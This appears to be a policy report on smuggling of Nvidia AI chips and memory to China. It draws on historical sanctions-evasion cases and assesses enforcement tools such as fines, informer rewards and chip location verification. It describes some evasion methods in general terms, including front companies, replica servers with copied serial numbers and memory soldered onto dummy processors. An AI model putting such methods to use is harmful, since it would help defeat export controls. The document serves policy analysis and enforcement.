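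Using data from 1950 to 2005, Early and Peksen (2020) found in *Shadow Economies and the Success of Economic Sanctions* that growth in the informal economy made sanctions more likely to succeed against democracies but had no significant effect on their success against other governments. They argue that a larger informal economy leaves democratic governments short of money. An authoritarian government therefore has less reason than a democratic one to fear the illegal trade that sanctions encourage, and more freedom to protect it.

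### What the lasting routes had in common

The routes lasted longest where another price gap remained after the embargo ended. Protection by officials also mattered, but it was not enough to keep a route operating.

| Route | Price gap after relief | Protection after relief | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit through Bulgaria | Small | No open patronage | Hidden trade gone by spring 1996 |
| Albanian companies | Small | Strong | Turned into pyramid schemes and collapsed |
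| Cigarettes through Montenegro | Large, from Italian taxes | Strong, by prosecutors' account | Continued for years, later revived |
| Iraqi kickbacks | None | None | Ended |
| Iraqi fuel | Large, from subsidies | Weak border policing | Continued |
| Oil to Rhodesia | None | Not needed | Became legal trade |
| Iranian trade through Dubai | Large for American goods | Substantial | Continued |

The Albanian companies had friends in government, but these connections could not replace their smuggling income. In Montenegro, the smugglers had both a price gap and protection, and the trade became enormous. This supports a modified version of the arbitrage view, in which a network can survive on any price gap its route can serve. The persistence view helps explain why Montenegro was so well placed to exploit the Italian price gap.

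Seven routes are too few to prove this, and it is easier to identify the important price gap once the outcome is known. Still, the pattern suggests looking for any price gap that would remain if Washington repealed its chip controls. Most of the gap could disappear, because Nvidia chips are not heavily taxed, as cigarettes are. China's own import limits are the most obvious reason part of it could remain.

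A firm with a substantial legal business can return to it when a control ends, which applies to Rhodesia's oil suppliers as well as the server distributors discussed earlier. A broker with no legal trade would have to find something else to sell or stop trading.

### Why the surviving routes are better known

Routes that disappear attract little attention, so the historical record probably makes smuggling networks look more durable than they are. Italian police recorded phone calls for 20 months and prosecutors filed hundreds of thousands of pages about Montenegro because its smugglers were still costing Italy money. Dadak could measure the Bulgarian route only because the central bank kept printing the commercial banks' figures in a footnote until 1998. If the bank had dropped the footnote a few years earlier, one of the clearest examples of a fading route might have gone unnoticed.

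This bias could be large. Suppose that 80 of 100 evasion routes disappear after an embargo ends. If researchers publish studies of 10 percent of the routes that disappear and 80 percent of those that survive, they will cover 8 that disappeared and 16 that survived. Two-thirds of the published cases will then show persistence, although only a fifth of all the routes persisted. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real rates.

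The evidence could also understate how many networks survived, because some that seemed to disappear may only have been dormant or better hidden, and few people were looking for them. According to a talk summarised by the Wilson Center, scholars had given Balkan organised crime very little attention, and newspapers often reported a large drug seizure in a few lines and never followed up.

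## Whether smugglers move to other goods and customers

How easily a smuggler can switch to a new trade after an embargo ends depends on how much of the old business is useful in the new one. A freight agent, a corrupt official or a payment channel can be useful for many kinds of goods, but an employee at a server maker who can release scarce servers is useful only for servers.

The invented network from earlier ($4 million to set up, $2 million a year to run, and a required return of 25 percent) can illustrate this. For a network that already exists,

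margin needed to enter a new trade = running cost + required return × setup cost × (1 − share that carries over)

If 90 percent of the setup carries over, the network needs a margin of $2.1 million a year to enter the new trade. If only 10 percent does, it needs $2.9 million, barely less than the $3 million a newcomer needs. The calculation assumes both trades cost the same to set up and run, which is rarely true, but it shows why smugglers should prefer goods close to the ones they know.

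### How Pakistan's nuclear buyers became sellers

A. Q. Khan's network first bought for Pakistan's government and later sold to three others. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. He went home in late 1975 with centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of which firms made the parts. From 1976 he ran a laboratory that bought from those firms and others for Pakistan's bomb programme.

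In 1987 members of A. Q. Khan's network sold Iran centrifuge drawings and some parts, reportedly for about $3 million. In the mid-1990s they sold Iran parts for 500 centrifuges. Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, and later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model. Pervez Musharraf, a former president of Pakistan, wrote in his memoirs that Khan had also sent nearly two dozen centrifuges to North Korea.

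Khan's network kept much of its buying operation when it turned to selling. It still dealt in centrifuges, used some of the same European suppliers and traded through Dubai. Pakistan was also replacing its first centrifuges with better ones, which left old parts to sell. But Libya's order was too big for the existing suppliers, so the network arranged new manufacturing, including at a factory in Malaysia. Customers could also be hard to win. In 1990, an intermediary acting in Khan's name offered Iraq help with building a bomb, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap and no deal followed.

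The Khan network added customers while Pakistan, its first, was still buying. It is evidence that smugglers can expand a trade, but not that they can replace one they have lost. Each new customer could also expose the network. In October 2003 Western officials intercepted centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and let inspectors examine what it had bought. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

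### American bootleggers after 1933

The United States banned the sale of alcohol from January 1920 until December 1933. Repeal immediately removed most of the bootleggers' market. But the federal tax on spirits rose to $2 a gallon in January 1934, and Kansas kept its own ban until 1948, Oklahoma until 1959 and Mississippi until 1966. Illegal distillers and smugglers kept operating where these taxes and bans left a price gap, as the cigarette smugglers in Montenegro did after the Yugoslav embargo.

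Some leading bootleggers went into the legal liquor business. Joseph Reinfeld of New Jersey became a licensed importer and sold the business to the Canadian distiller Seagram in 1940. Others concentrated on gambling. Frank Costello ran slot machines in New York, then moved into New Orleans after Mayor La Guardia began a campaign against the machines in 1934. Moe Dalitz ran illegal casinos in Ohio and Kentucky before taking over the Desert Inn, a legal casino that opened in Las Vegas in 1950.

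Bootleggers who moved into gambling after Prohibition brought money, partners and experience of paying off police and politicians. An illegal casino is hard to hide, so official protection was at least as valuable in gambling as it had been in liquor. But some bootleggers already had gambling interests before repeal, so the change was less abrupt than it looks.

Famous gangsters are also a poor sample of bootleggers. Thousands of people made or sold illegal alcohol, and most left no record of what they did after Prohibition. The national homicide rate fell from 9.7 per 100,000 people in 1933 to about 6.4 in 1939. Many other things changed in those years, but a fall that large would be surprising if most bootleggers had moved into equally violent trades.

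### Mexican groups in mines, farms and pipelines

Mexican drug-trafficking groups moved much further from their original trade. In 2014 a senior federal official said that drugs were no longer the main source of income for some of them, citing the Knights Templar in the western state of Michoacán. Herrera and Martinez-Alvarez (2022), in *Diversifying violence*, say the groups branched out because they needed money to fight one another and the army, which President Calderón had sent against them in late 2006, and because they wanted to control the places where they operated.

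Most of the new income came from extortion. The Knights Templar charged lime growers 1,000 pesos a hectare, and criminal groups charged mining companies $2 to $5 for each ton of ore. In the town of Aguililla, where mines produced 5,000 tons a day, a $4 charge brought in $20,000 a day, or about $7 million a year. Some groups also mined illegally. The extortion continued after vigilantes drove the Templars out of Aguililla, because the vigilantes charged the mines $2 a ton to fund their own armed struggle.

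Herrera and Martinez-Alvarez tested whether natural resources attract criminal violence by comparing the homicide rates of young men in 2,450 municipalities from 2007 to 2011. They allowed for drug production, the number of criminal groups and other differences. The rate was 31 to 80 percent higher in municipalities that mined gold, silver or copper than in those that did not, and 20 to 26 percent higher in those that grew export crops. But the rate did not rise or fall with a municipality's income from these goods. The researchers suggest that criminal groups wanted control of resource-rich places and paid little attention to commodity prices.

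Research on farm exports has reached conflicting conclusions. Estancona and Tiscornia (2022) argue that criminals move in when a crop's export value rises quickly. Erickson and Owen (2022), in *Blood Avocados?*, compared Mexican municipalities as they gained permission to export avocados and found that cartel-related killings fell substantially. One explanation they considered is that better legal work makes crime less attractive. That result fits poorly with the simple view that criminals move into whatever trade is most profitable, but the study measured killings, and a group that extorts money successfully may not need to kill many people.

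Oil theft provides more direct evidence of groups changing trades. Battiston, Daniele and colleagues (2024), in *Fuelling Organised Crime*, found that after the crackdown on drugs, cartel presence grew more in municipalities with oil pipelines than in those without. They also found more illegal taps in pipeline municipalities where the party in favour of the crackdown had narrowly won local elections than where it had narrowly lost. The winner of such close elections is almost a matter of chance, so the crackdown seems to have pushed some criminals into stealing fuel.

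The groups responsible for the growth were mainly challengers with a small share of the drug trade, and different groups came to specialise in different crimes. If chip smuggling follows this pattern, small dealers will try new goods sooner than the large brokers, who have more to lose by neglecting their existing business.

Mexican criminal groups have kept their other trades. GI-TOC's *Frontiers of plunder* (2026) puts illegal timber in the state of Chihuahua at about $172 million a year, as much as the legal trade. But much of this expansion depended on threats and control of territory, and nothing in the known chip cases suggests that chip smugglers use threats or control territory. The Mexican groups were also responding to a crackdown while drugs remained illegal, so their experience is better evidence of how smugglers respond to enforcement than of how they respond to repeal.

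### From gaming cards to data-centre chips

A chip dealer can change products far more easily than a drug cartel can, because many of the customers and suppliers stay the same. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) reports that the servers allegedly contained A100 and H100 data-centre chips and RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards.

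Earthmade's website offers ordinary Supermicro servers and some Nvidia products (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Kovar dates the alleged scheme to 2023 and 2024, but Nvidia did not release the RTX 5090 until January 2025, so it is unclear whether any of those cards reached China. Still, the mix of products suggests a computer hardware dealer who sold whatever customers wanted, and nothing in the allegations indicates that Lui gave up one trade for another.

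A gaming-card dealer can also become a smuggler by selling the same product after export rules change. The October 2023 rule covered the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card. Someone who had sold it lawfully to Chinese customers that summer already had the supplier, buyers and freight agent needed to sell it illegally that winter. If the US government lifted the restriction, the dealer could use nearly all of the same setup to sell the card legally again.

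Bitworks, an Alabama distributor, is another hardware business accused of supplying smugglers. Prosecutors accused its founder, Brian Raymond, of taking part in the smuggling alleged in the Janford Realtor case. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that Bitworks sold products from AMD, Nvidia, PNY and Sapphire. PNY and Sapphire are best known for graphics cards.

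The link with cryptocurrency is weaker. The known cases include no clear example of a mining-machine dealer who became an AI chip smuggler, although dealers who had supplied miners had a good reason to look for new customers just as smuggling became profitable. Many miners of the currency Ethereum used gaming cards until September 2022, when a software change ended Ethereum mining, and the first AI chip controls came the following month. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that one of the defendants in the failed 750-server order allegedly proposed looking for buyers who needed chips for "AI, cloud, bit mining etc." But that defendant was a marketing executive, and proposing to sell chips to miners is not evidence of having worked as a mining-machine dealer.

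Smugglers who stick with Nvidia products may be able to keep operating through many rule changes. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California with exporting restricted Nvidia chips from October 2022, the month the controls began, until July 2025. If the allegations are true, the pair continued exporting while the US government changed the list of restricted chips twice.

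### Customers in Russia

Smugglers who lose their Chinese customers might look for other buyers under sanctions, as the Khan network found buyers in Iran and Libya. Russia is the obvious candidate. A 2024 US Senate investigation, which Gerut cites, found that American technology in Russian weapons often passes through Chinese smuggling networks. Ukrainian officials counted 2,797 foreign components in those weapons, 72 percent of them American.

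None of the brokers in the cases described here is accused of supplying both AI chips to China and parts to Russia. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, which announced the Hao Global case, describes chips bound for China "and Other Restricted Locations", but the phrase is too vague to show that the group had Russian customers.

The two trades also move chips in opposite directions across China's border. A network supplying AI chips to China has to get them into the country, which requires a foreign supplier and a false end user. Many of the parts in Russian weapons are cheap, widely used chips that Chinese companies can buy lawfully, so a broker in China only has to get them out. A lawyer quoted by Gerut names Turkey, the Emirates and the Maldives as typical stops for goods bound for Russia or China, whereas the AI chip cases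 mostly involve Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand.

Looser controls on China could lead Chinese dealers to start supplying Russia. If they could import Nvidia servers freely while Russia remained barred, the servers would cost more in Russia than in China. Dealers in Shenzhen who already know the product would need only Russian customers and a way to take payment. Russia would probably be a much smaller market than China, so it might support a few brokers but not a trade as large as the current one.

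### Memory chips and chipmaking equipment

In 2026, smugglers' clearest move into another controlled good was into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Since December 2024, the United States has required a licence to send advanced HBM to China separately from a processor. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reports that smugglers have begun to adopt a technique for getting around this requirement. The technique relies on a gap in the rules, so part of the trade may be lawful.

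The one smuggler described in detail doesn't seem to have come from the Nvidia trade. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* describes a man in his 40s who speaks Chinese and Korean, has a background in the Korean chip industry, and runs a chip design firm. He therefore knew the product and had a reason to order memory in bulk, unlike an ordinary server broker. A similar flow in 2025 reportedly involved an established distributor and Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip design company, which denied breaking any export rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis believed this flow had stopped by September 2025. The trade therefore seems to have returned with different people, as the arbitrage view would predict.

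A stack of this memory fits on a fingertip and sells in China for about $4,000. At that price, 700 stacks would sell for as much as a B300 server did in early November. Couriers reportedly carry the stacks over the border from Hong Kong in luggage and cars, so a smuggler who already has people at that crossing could probably enter the final stage of the trade cheaply.

Other smugglers carry ordinary electronics across the border between Hong Kong and Shenzhen. In July 2026 Hong Kong customs officers found about 225,000 chips in a private car heading for Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026). The chips were worth about $790,000 in total, or $3.50 each, so they can't have been AI chips. The drivers and couriers in such schemes would still have goods to carry if Washington repealed the AI chip controls.

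Demand for smuggled memory may grow as demand for smuggled Nvidia chips falls. Chinese AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and investigators have found Samsung and SK Hynix memory inside Huawei's. SemiAnalysis estimated that China had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, including roughly 7 million that Samsung delivered in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 rule and its enforcement. As that stock runs down, a successful Chinese substitute for Nvidia chips could create more business for memory smugglers. Smuggling would then have shifted to a component, though different people might be doing it.

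Chip smugglers are less likely to move into chipmaking equipment, because the machines need installation, spare parts and regular servicing, as the Toshiba milling machines did in Leningrad. A manufacturer can provide these, but a broker who mainly ships goods usually can't. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a $252 million penalty against one such manufacturer, the American company Applied Materials, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary.

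### Whether chip smugglers could sell model weights

Moving to model weights would be a much bigger change for a chip smuggler than moving to memory. The hard part of chip smuggling is buying the goods and getting them across borders without revealing the real customer. With weights, the main difficulty is getting the files off the developer's computers, which requires an insider with access or someone able to break in. The contacts that allegedly made the Supermicro scheme possible could obtain servers, but they had no special access to the models that customers ran on them.

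This is a rough judgement of what an established chip-smuggling network could reuse:

| What the network has | For other Nvidia chips | For memory chips | For stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts at suppliers | Very useful | Mostly new ones needed | Entirely new ones needed |
| Freight and customs contacts | Very useful | Useful | Almost useless |
| Front companies | Very useful | Useful | Useful mainly for payment |
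| Payment channels | Very useful | Very useful | Useful |
| Buyers in China | The same | Mostly chipmakers | Probably some of the same |

The Soviet Union divided similar work between spies, who obtained secret documents, and commercial brokers, who obtained bulk machinery. A government that wanted a rival's weights would probably turn to its intelligence service, which already recruits insiders and employs hackers, before a server dealer.

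Khan's network sold both hardware and secrets, supplying Libya with centrifuge parts and drawings for a nuclear weapon. But Khan was an insider who had taken the centrifuge designs out of the Netherlands and later had access to Pakistan's nuclear secrets. A chip-smuggling network might sell model weights in the same way if someone from an AI developer joined it, but its skill in moving servers would do little to help it recruit such a person.

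Buyers and payment channels are a more plausible link between chip smuggling and the sale of stolen weights. Running a large stolen model takes many chips, so some customers for smuggled servers would also be likely customers for weights. A thief who has stolen weights may not know which Chinese companies would buy them or how to collect the money. A chip broker may know both, and could introduce the two sides for a commission.

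The sums chip smugglers handle suggest that their payment channels would be large enough for other goods and customers. Prosecutors say that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. In the Hao Global case, The Wire China reports that Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global in January 2025. Two days later, Hao Global's owner paid the same amount to Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. In both cases, the money for the chips passed through a company that was not their final user.

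None of these cases involves stolen weights, and a successful chip broker would have little reason to deal in them. Doing so could bring espionage charges and the attention of intelligence agencies, which would endanger a very profitable business. At November 2026 prices, a broker could earn more than $2 million on a single B300 server. The temptation would be greater after the chip controls were repealed, when the broker had lost that income but still knew the buyers.

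## Whether hardware design and enforcement shrink chip smuggling or reroute it

Smuggling chips, unlike stealing model weights, usually means moving heavy machines to someone who can power, cool and repair them. These physical demands affect who can join the trade and where officials can look for it. But officials who close one smuggling route may only push the trade onto another.

### Cards, servers and racks

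Nvidia's data-centre chips reach customers in three main forms. A single card slots into an ordinary server. Most of the large known cases involve eight-chip servers. A liquid-cooled rack, such as the GB300 NVL72, joins 72 chips so that they work as one machine. These are approximate figures, and the rack price dates from before the shortage of 2026, so a rack probably costs more now:

| | H200 card | Eight-chip B300 server | 72-chip rack |
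|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.2 kg | 150 kg | 1,400 kg |
| Power | 0.6 kW | 14 kW | 130 kW |
| American price | $30,000 | $620,000 | $3.5 million |
| Price per kilogram | $25,000 | $4,100 | $2,500 |

AI hardware costs little to transport relative to its price. Even at $10 a kilogram, flying a server to another country would cost $1,500, or about a quarter of 1 percent of its price. Weight matters more because heavier hardware takes more people and equipment to handle. One person can carry a card, which is worth about half as much per kilogram as the gold that couriers took to Dubai in 2012. A server needs several people or a lift, and a rack needs a forklift, a truck and a building with the right pipes.

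Memory chips are worth far more by weight than servers. A $4,000 stack of high-bandwidth memory weighs well under a gram, so a kilogram would be worth more than $4 million. This helps explain why smugglers can carry memory across the border in luggage but move servers as freight.

Single cards therefore suit small sellers, who can store them in an office and sell them one at a time. But a company training a large model needs fast links among hundreds or thousands of chips, which cards mostly lack. Small sellers can supply a university laboratory or a firm that runs finished models, but a large AI developer needs someone who can get servers in bulk.

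Racks are easier to smuggle through large front companies than small ones, because few businesses other than data-centre operators can plausibly order one and a single seizure would cost the smuggler millions of dollars. If Nvidia sold its best chips only in racks, small dealers would probably lose access to them, and smuggling would depend on a few large companies that officials could watch. But Nvidia still sells eight-chip servers, and dealers in Shenzhen were offering them openly in November 2026.

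### Power, repairs and falling value

A B300 server uses about as much electricity as a dozen American homes, and a liquid-cooled rack of 72 chips uses as much as a hundred. A company that already has a data centre can install a smuggled server without much help. A rack is harder to run, because a leak or a failed pump could stop all 72 chips, and few people outside Nvidia's authorised partners know how to repair the system.

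Nvidia offers service and support only for authorised products, which ought to make smuggled chips less attractive. The disadvantage looks small for servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American research centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year. At that rate, a buyer with 2,000 smuggled chips would need about nine replacements a year and could keep spares to cover them.

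China also has independent repair shops, so buyers there don't have to go back to a smuggler whenever something breaks. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen firms in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, and that one handled up to 500 a month. That volume probably means that chips in China are used more heavily and fail more often than those at the American centre, or that many of the repairs are for faults the American study didn't count. At the American centre's failure rate, one shop would have to serve 1.3 million chips to receive 500 failed ones a month.

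Software ties buyers to Nvidia more than to any smuggler, because buyers can download Nvidia's drivers and programming tools, and a smuggled chip runs the same programs as a legal one. If the controls ended, the repair shops could stay open for years, because the chips already in China would still need repairs. But these shops are part of the visible trade inside China, and their survival would not mean that anyone was still smuggling.

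Chips usually lose value quickly as faster ones arrive. The hourly price of renting an H100 fell from as much as $8 in 2023 to around $2 in late 2024. Prices can also rise, as B300 rental prices did by 70 percent in the year to October 2026, but a smuggler can't count on another shortage. If a $620,000 server loses value at 30 percent a year, holding it for six months costs about $100,000.

A dormant network should therefore keep its contacts and sell its stock. Smugglers of gold or guns have an advantage here, because they can store goods until the next embargo. A chip smuggler has to find a way to get each new generation of chips, so the contacts most worth keeping are people who will still control supply in a few years. An employee of a server maker fits that description better than a broker who happens to have a batch of H100s.

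Falling values also put pressure on whoever owns the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. At the same assumed rate, the chips, worth $16 billion in total, would lose about $470 million in value a month.

### Why enforcement might break the networks

The best reason to think enforcement could work is that governments have done so little of it. Past smuggling into China rarely led to penalties, as CNAS notes, so earlier export controls may have failed more because policing was weak than because smugglers are resilient.

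BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls, according to budget figures that CNAS cites. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported cases. At the November 2026 peak price, the gross profit on 20 smuggled B300 servers would equal BIS's annual enforcement budget.

BIS as a whole had a budget of $191 million in 2025. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026 and then $450 million for 2027, though Avellar and Grunewald think even the larger sum would not fully make up the shortfall. BIS has also had few staff abroad. In 2023, one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes three of the countries where BIS now sees a high risk of diversion.

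Officials also have few companies to watch at the top of the supply chain, mainly Nvidia, TSMC and a few major distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as distributors. Below them are many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the buyer intends to divert the chips. They must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning the facts, but once a chip has changed hands three times, it is hard to show that anyone knew it would be diverted. CNAS proposes that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of owner.

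Fines should deter manufacturers much more easily than brokers. BIS's penalty against Applied Materials was twice the value of the illegal shipments. Suppose BIS always imposed fines at that rate. A server builder that earns a tenth of the sale price would lose money on illegal sales if BIS caught more than one in 20 (0.1 ÷ 2). A broker who sells servers for double what they cost would lose money only if BIS caught more than half (1 ÷ 2). A broker selling at the November peak, for about five and a half times the American price, would still profit even if BIS fined every sale. To deter that broker, officials would have to seize the proceeds or imprison the broker.

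Epoch AI's detection rate of about 25 percent is between the thresholds for the builder and the ordinary broker. But it includes cases that only journalists discovered, so the share of smuggling that officials punish must be lower.

Smugglers prosecuted in the United States risk prison. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, faced up to 10 years at a sentencing hearing set for 18 February 2026, according to Dallas Express' *Houston Man Pleads Guilty in $160M Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Ring*. The case involved at least $160 million in actual and attempted exports, and officials seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Published accounts of the known cases give far more detail about arrests and pleas than about punishments, so it is hard to judge how much prison time a smuggler should expect.

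### Rewards for informers

CNAS recommends paying people who report smuggling, modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. CNAS thinks several of the 2024 chip cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. At the same percentages, an informer would receive $20 million to $60 million from a $200 million penalty.

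Rewards for reporting smuggling should damage large schemes more than small ones, because more people know about the large ones. Suppose each person who knows about a scheme has a 5 percent chance of reporting it each year. A scheme with ten such people has a 60 percent chance of going a year unreported ((1 − 0.05)^10), and a scheme with two has a 90 percent chance. If rewards raised each person's chance of reporting to 15 percent, the large scheme's chance of going unreported would fall to 20 percent and the small one's to 72 percent.

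The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create such a programme at BIS, has strong support in Congress. A House committee approved it 43 to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), and the Senate passed it unanimously in May, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The full House had not voted on it by then.

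### What an inspector can check

An inspector can check a random sample of machines instead of every one. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. If 5 percent of the servers at a site were missing or fake, a random check of 59 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^59). If a third were, a check of eight would have about the same chance.

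Random checks work only if the inspector knows which machines should be there. BIS has records of what exporters shipped, but these are not a current inventory of each data centre. The inspector also has to test that the machines work, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly used replicas with copied serial numbers.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that, instead of sending inspectors to the chips, BIS pick chips at random from a register and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to meet the deadline. Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia would be sensible places to start.

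Visits to registered data centres would miss chips held in an unregistered warehouse, so BIS would still need tips, trade records and intelligence. International inspectors had the same problem in Iraq in the 1980s, when they visited its declared nuclear sites and failed to detect its secret weapons programme.

### How reply times can locate a chip

Location verification could give BIS much of this information without a visit. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which proves that the right chip answered. No signal can travel faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

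greatest possible distance = speed of light in fibre × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for up to 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 15 milliseconds, it should be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may just be busy.

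The method would cost little compared with the value of the smuggling it is meant to curb. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that changing the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million, and that running a worldwide set of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100. Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, but customers will choose whether to use it, and those who buy from smugglers presumably won't.

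The main technical limit is network congestion, which can vary the time a stationary chip takes to reply. Each millisecond of variation adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty to the chip's location. Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a small 5G radio inside the chip's package so that replies bypass the owner's computers. In their simulations, nearly all replies over a specially configured 5G connection arrived within 2.6 milliseconds of the fastest, equivalent to 260 kilometres. On ordinary 5G the variation was about 39 milliseconds, or 3,900 kilometres, roughly the distance from Singapore to Shanghai.

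Their design would also let a chip run only while it had recent permission. A chip that missed a check would pause until it passed the next one, and the system would flag it after nine misses in 1,000 checks. If misses were independent, a legitimately used chip would trigger a false alarm about once in a million sets of 1,000 checks. That estimate may be optimistic, because a local network fault could cause many misses in a row.

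Much of the 5G design remains untested. The researchers simulated one chip on an otherwise empty connection, but in a data centre hundreds or thousands of chips would share a connection. They have not simulated checking the chip's location against the phone company's records. The design also needs new hardware, so it could not help find chips that Nvidia has already sold.

More ambitious designs would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. One of them, a tamper-resistant counter that measures how much computing a chip has done, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Ansari warns that such designs depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may not last. If Chinese factories catch up, both the controls built into Nvidia's hardware and the smuggling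 of Nvidia chips will matter less.

Even a perfect location system would work only when a chip is running and connected, so it could not follow a server through ports and warehouses, where diversion usually happens. Someone would also have to act on what it finds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes adding location features to chips as a manageable technical problem and enforcing export controls as a much harder one. If a chip turned up in Shenzhen, American officials could not collect it. They could, however, trace who first bought it and stop that buyer from getting more, which would threaten the supply of future chips.

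### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require location verification for exported AI chips through inspections, company declarations or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in strength, and declarations would add little because smugglers already sign false ones.

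The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own project support Foster's account for the basic method, but the association is right that it has had little testing at scale.

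The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By 8 December it was in the House's text of the defence bill but was not yet law, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

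The defence bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Guaranteeing a minimum length for the ban could make smuggling a safer investment. The hypothetical network from earlier has a margin of $5 million a year, or $3 million after running costs. In 18 months it would earn $4.5 million, enough to recover its $4 million setup cost. In three months, the length of the H20 restriction, it would earn only $750,000. Congress may therefore need to strengthen enforcement at the same time to avoid attracting new smugglers.

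### Evidence that smuggling moves when officials block it

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from drug trafficking. In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015), the economist Melissa Dell compared close local elections in Mexico, as Battiston and colleagues later did in their study of fuel theft. Dell modelled traffickers as taking the cheapest road route to the American border. She assumed that a narrow victory for the conservative PAN party, which supported the crackdown on trafficking, closed the roads through a town. She then used the model to predict which towns traffickers would use instead.

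When the model predicted a new route through a town, the value of the drugs that officials seized there rose by almost a fifth. Violence also increased along the alternative routes. Dell's results are strong evidence that traffickers reroute in response to enforcement, but they do not show that the same quantity of drugs reached the border. Some shipments may have stopped because the new routes cost too much.

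AI chips should be easier to reroute than drugs in Mexico. Servers usually travel by air, and a detour through another Asian airport adds little to the cost of a $620,000 machine. Rules aimed at particular countries, such as the November 2026 licence requirement for five of them, are therefore likely to reroute much of the trade.

Losing a supplier is a harder problem for a smuggler than losing a route. *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, a 2014 paper by Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot, describes the simulation mentioned earlier, in which a criminal network replaced lost members and became more closely connected. The simulation used Dutch police intelligence on a network of cannabis growers and tested the removal of different members, including those with the most contacts and those with particular skills.

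According to the same study, a closely connected network is also more exposed, and the researchers advise police to act early, before a network has reorganised. Cannabis growers also have a large pool of recruits, whereas far fewer people can release a thousand Nvidia servers, and each arrest makes the others more cautious. The Dutch result probably applies well to brokers and freight agents, but poorly to insiders at server builders.

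Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue more broadly in *Whack-a-Chip* that Chinese AI companies will get round hardware controls whatever route officials close. They show that the Chinese company Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, then a leading open-weight model, on H20s it could buy legally, and describe how it used efficient software to make up for the weaker hardware. Other companies stockpiled chips before new rules took effect, bought them through subsidiaries or rented them abroad. Two firms under American sanctions, iFlytek and SenseTime, reportedly used rented A100s.

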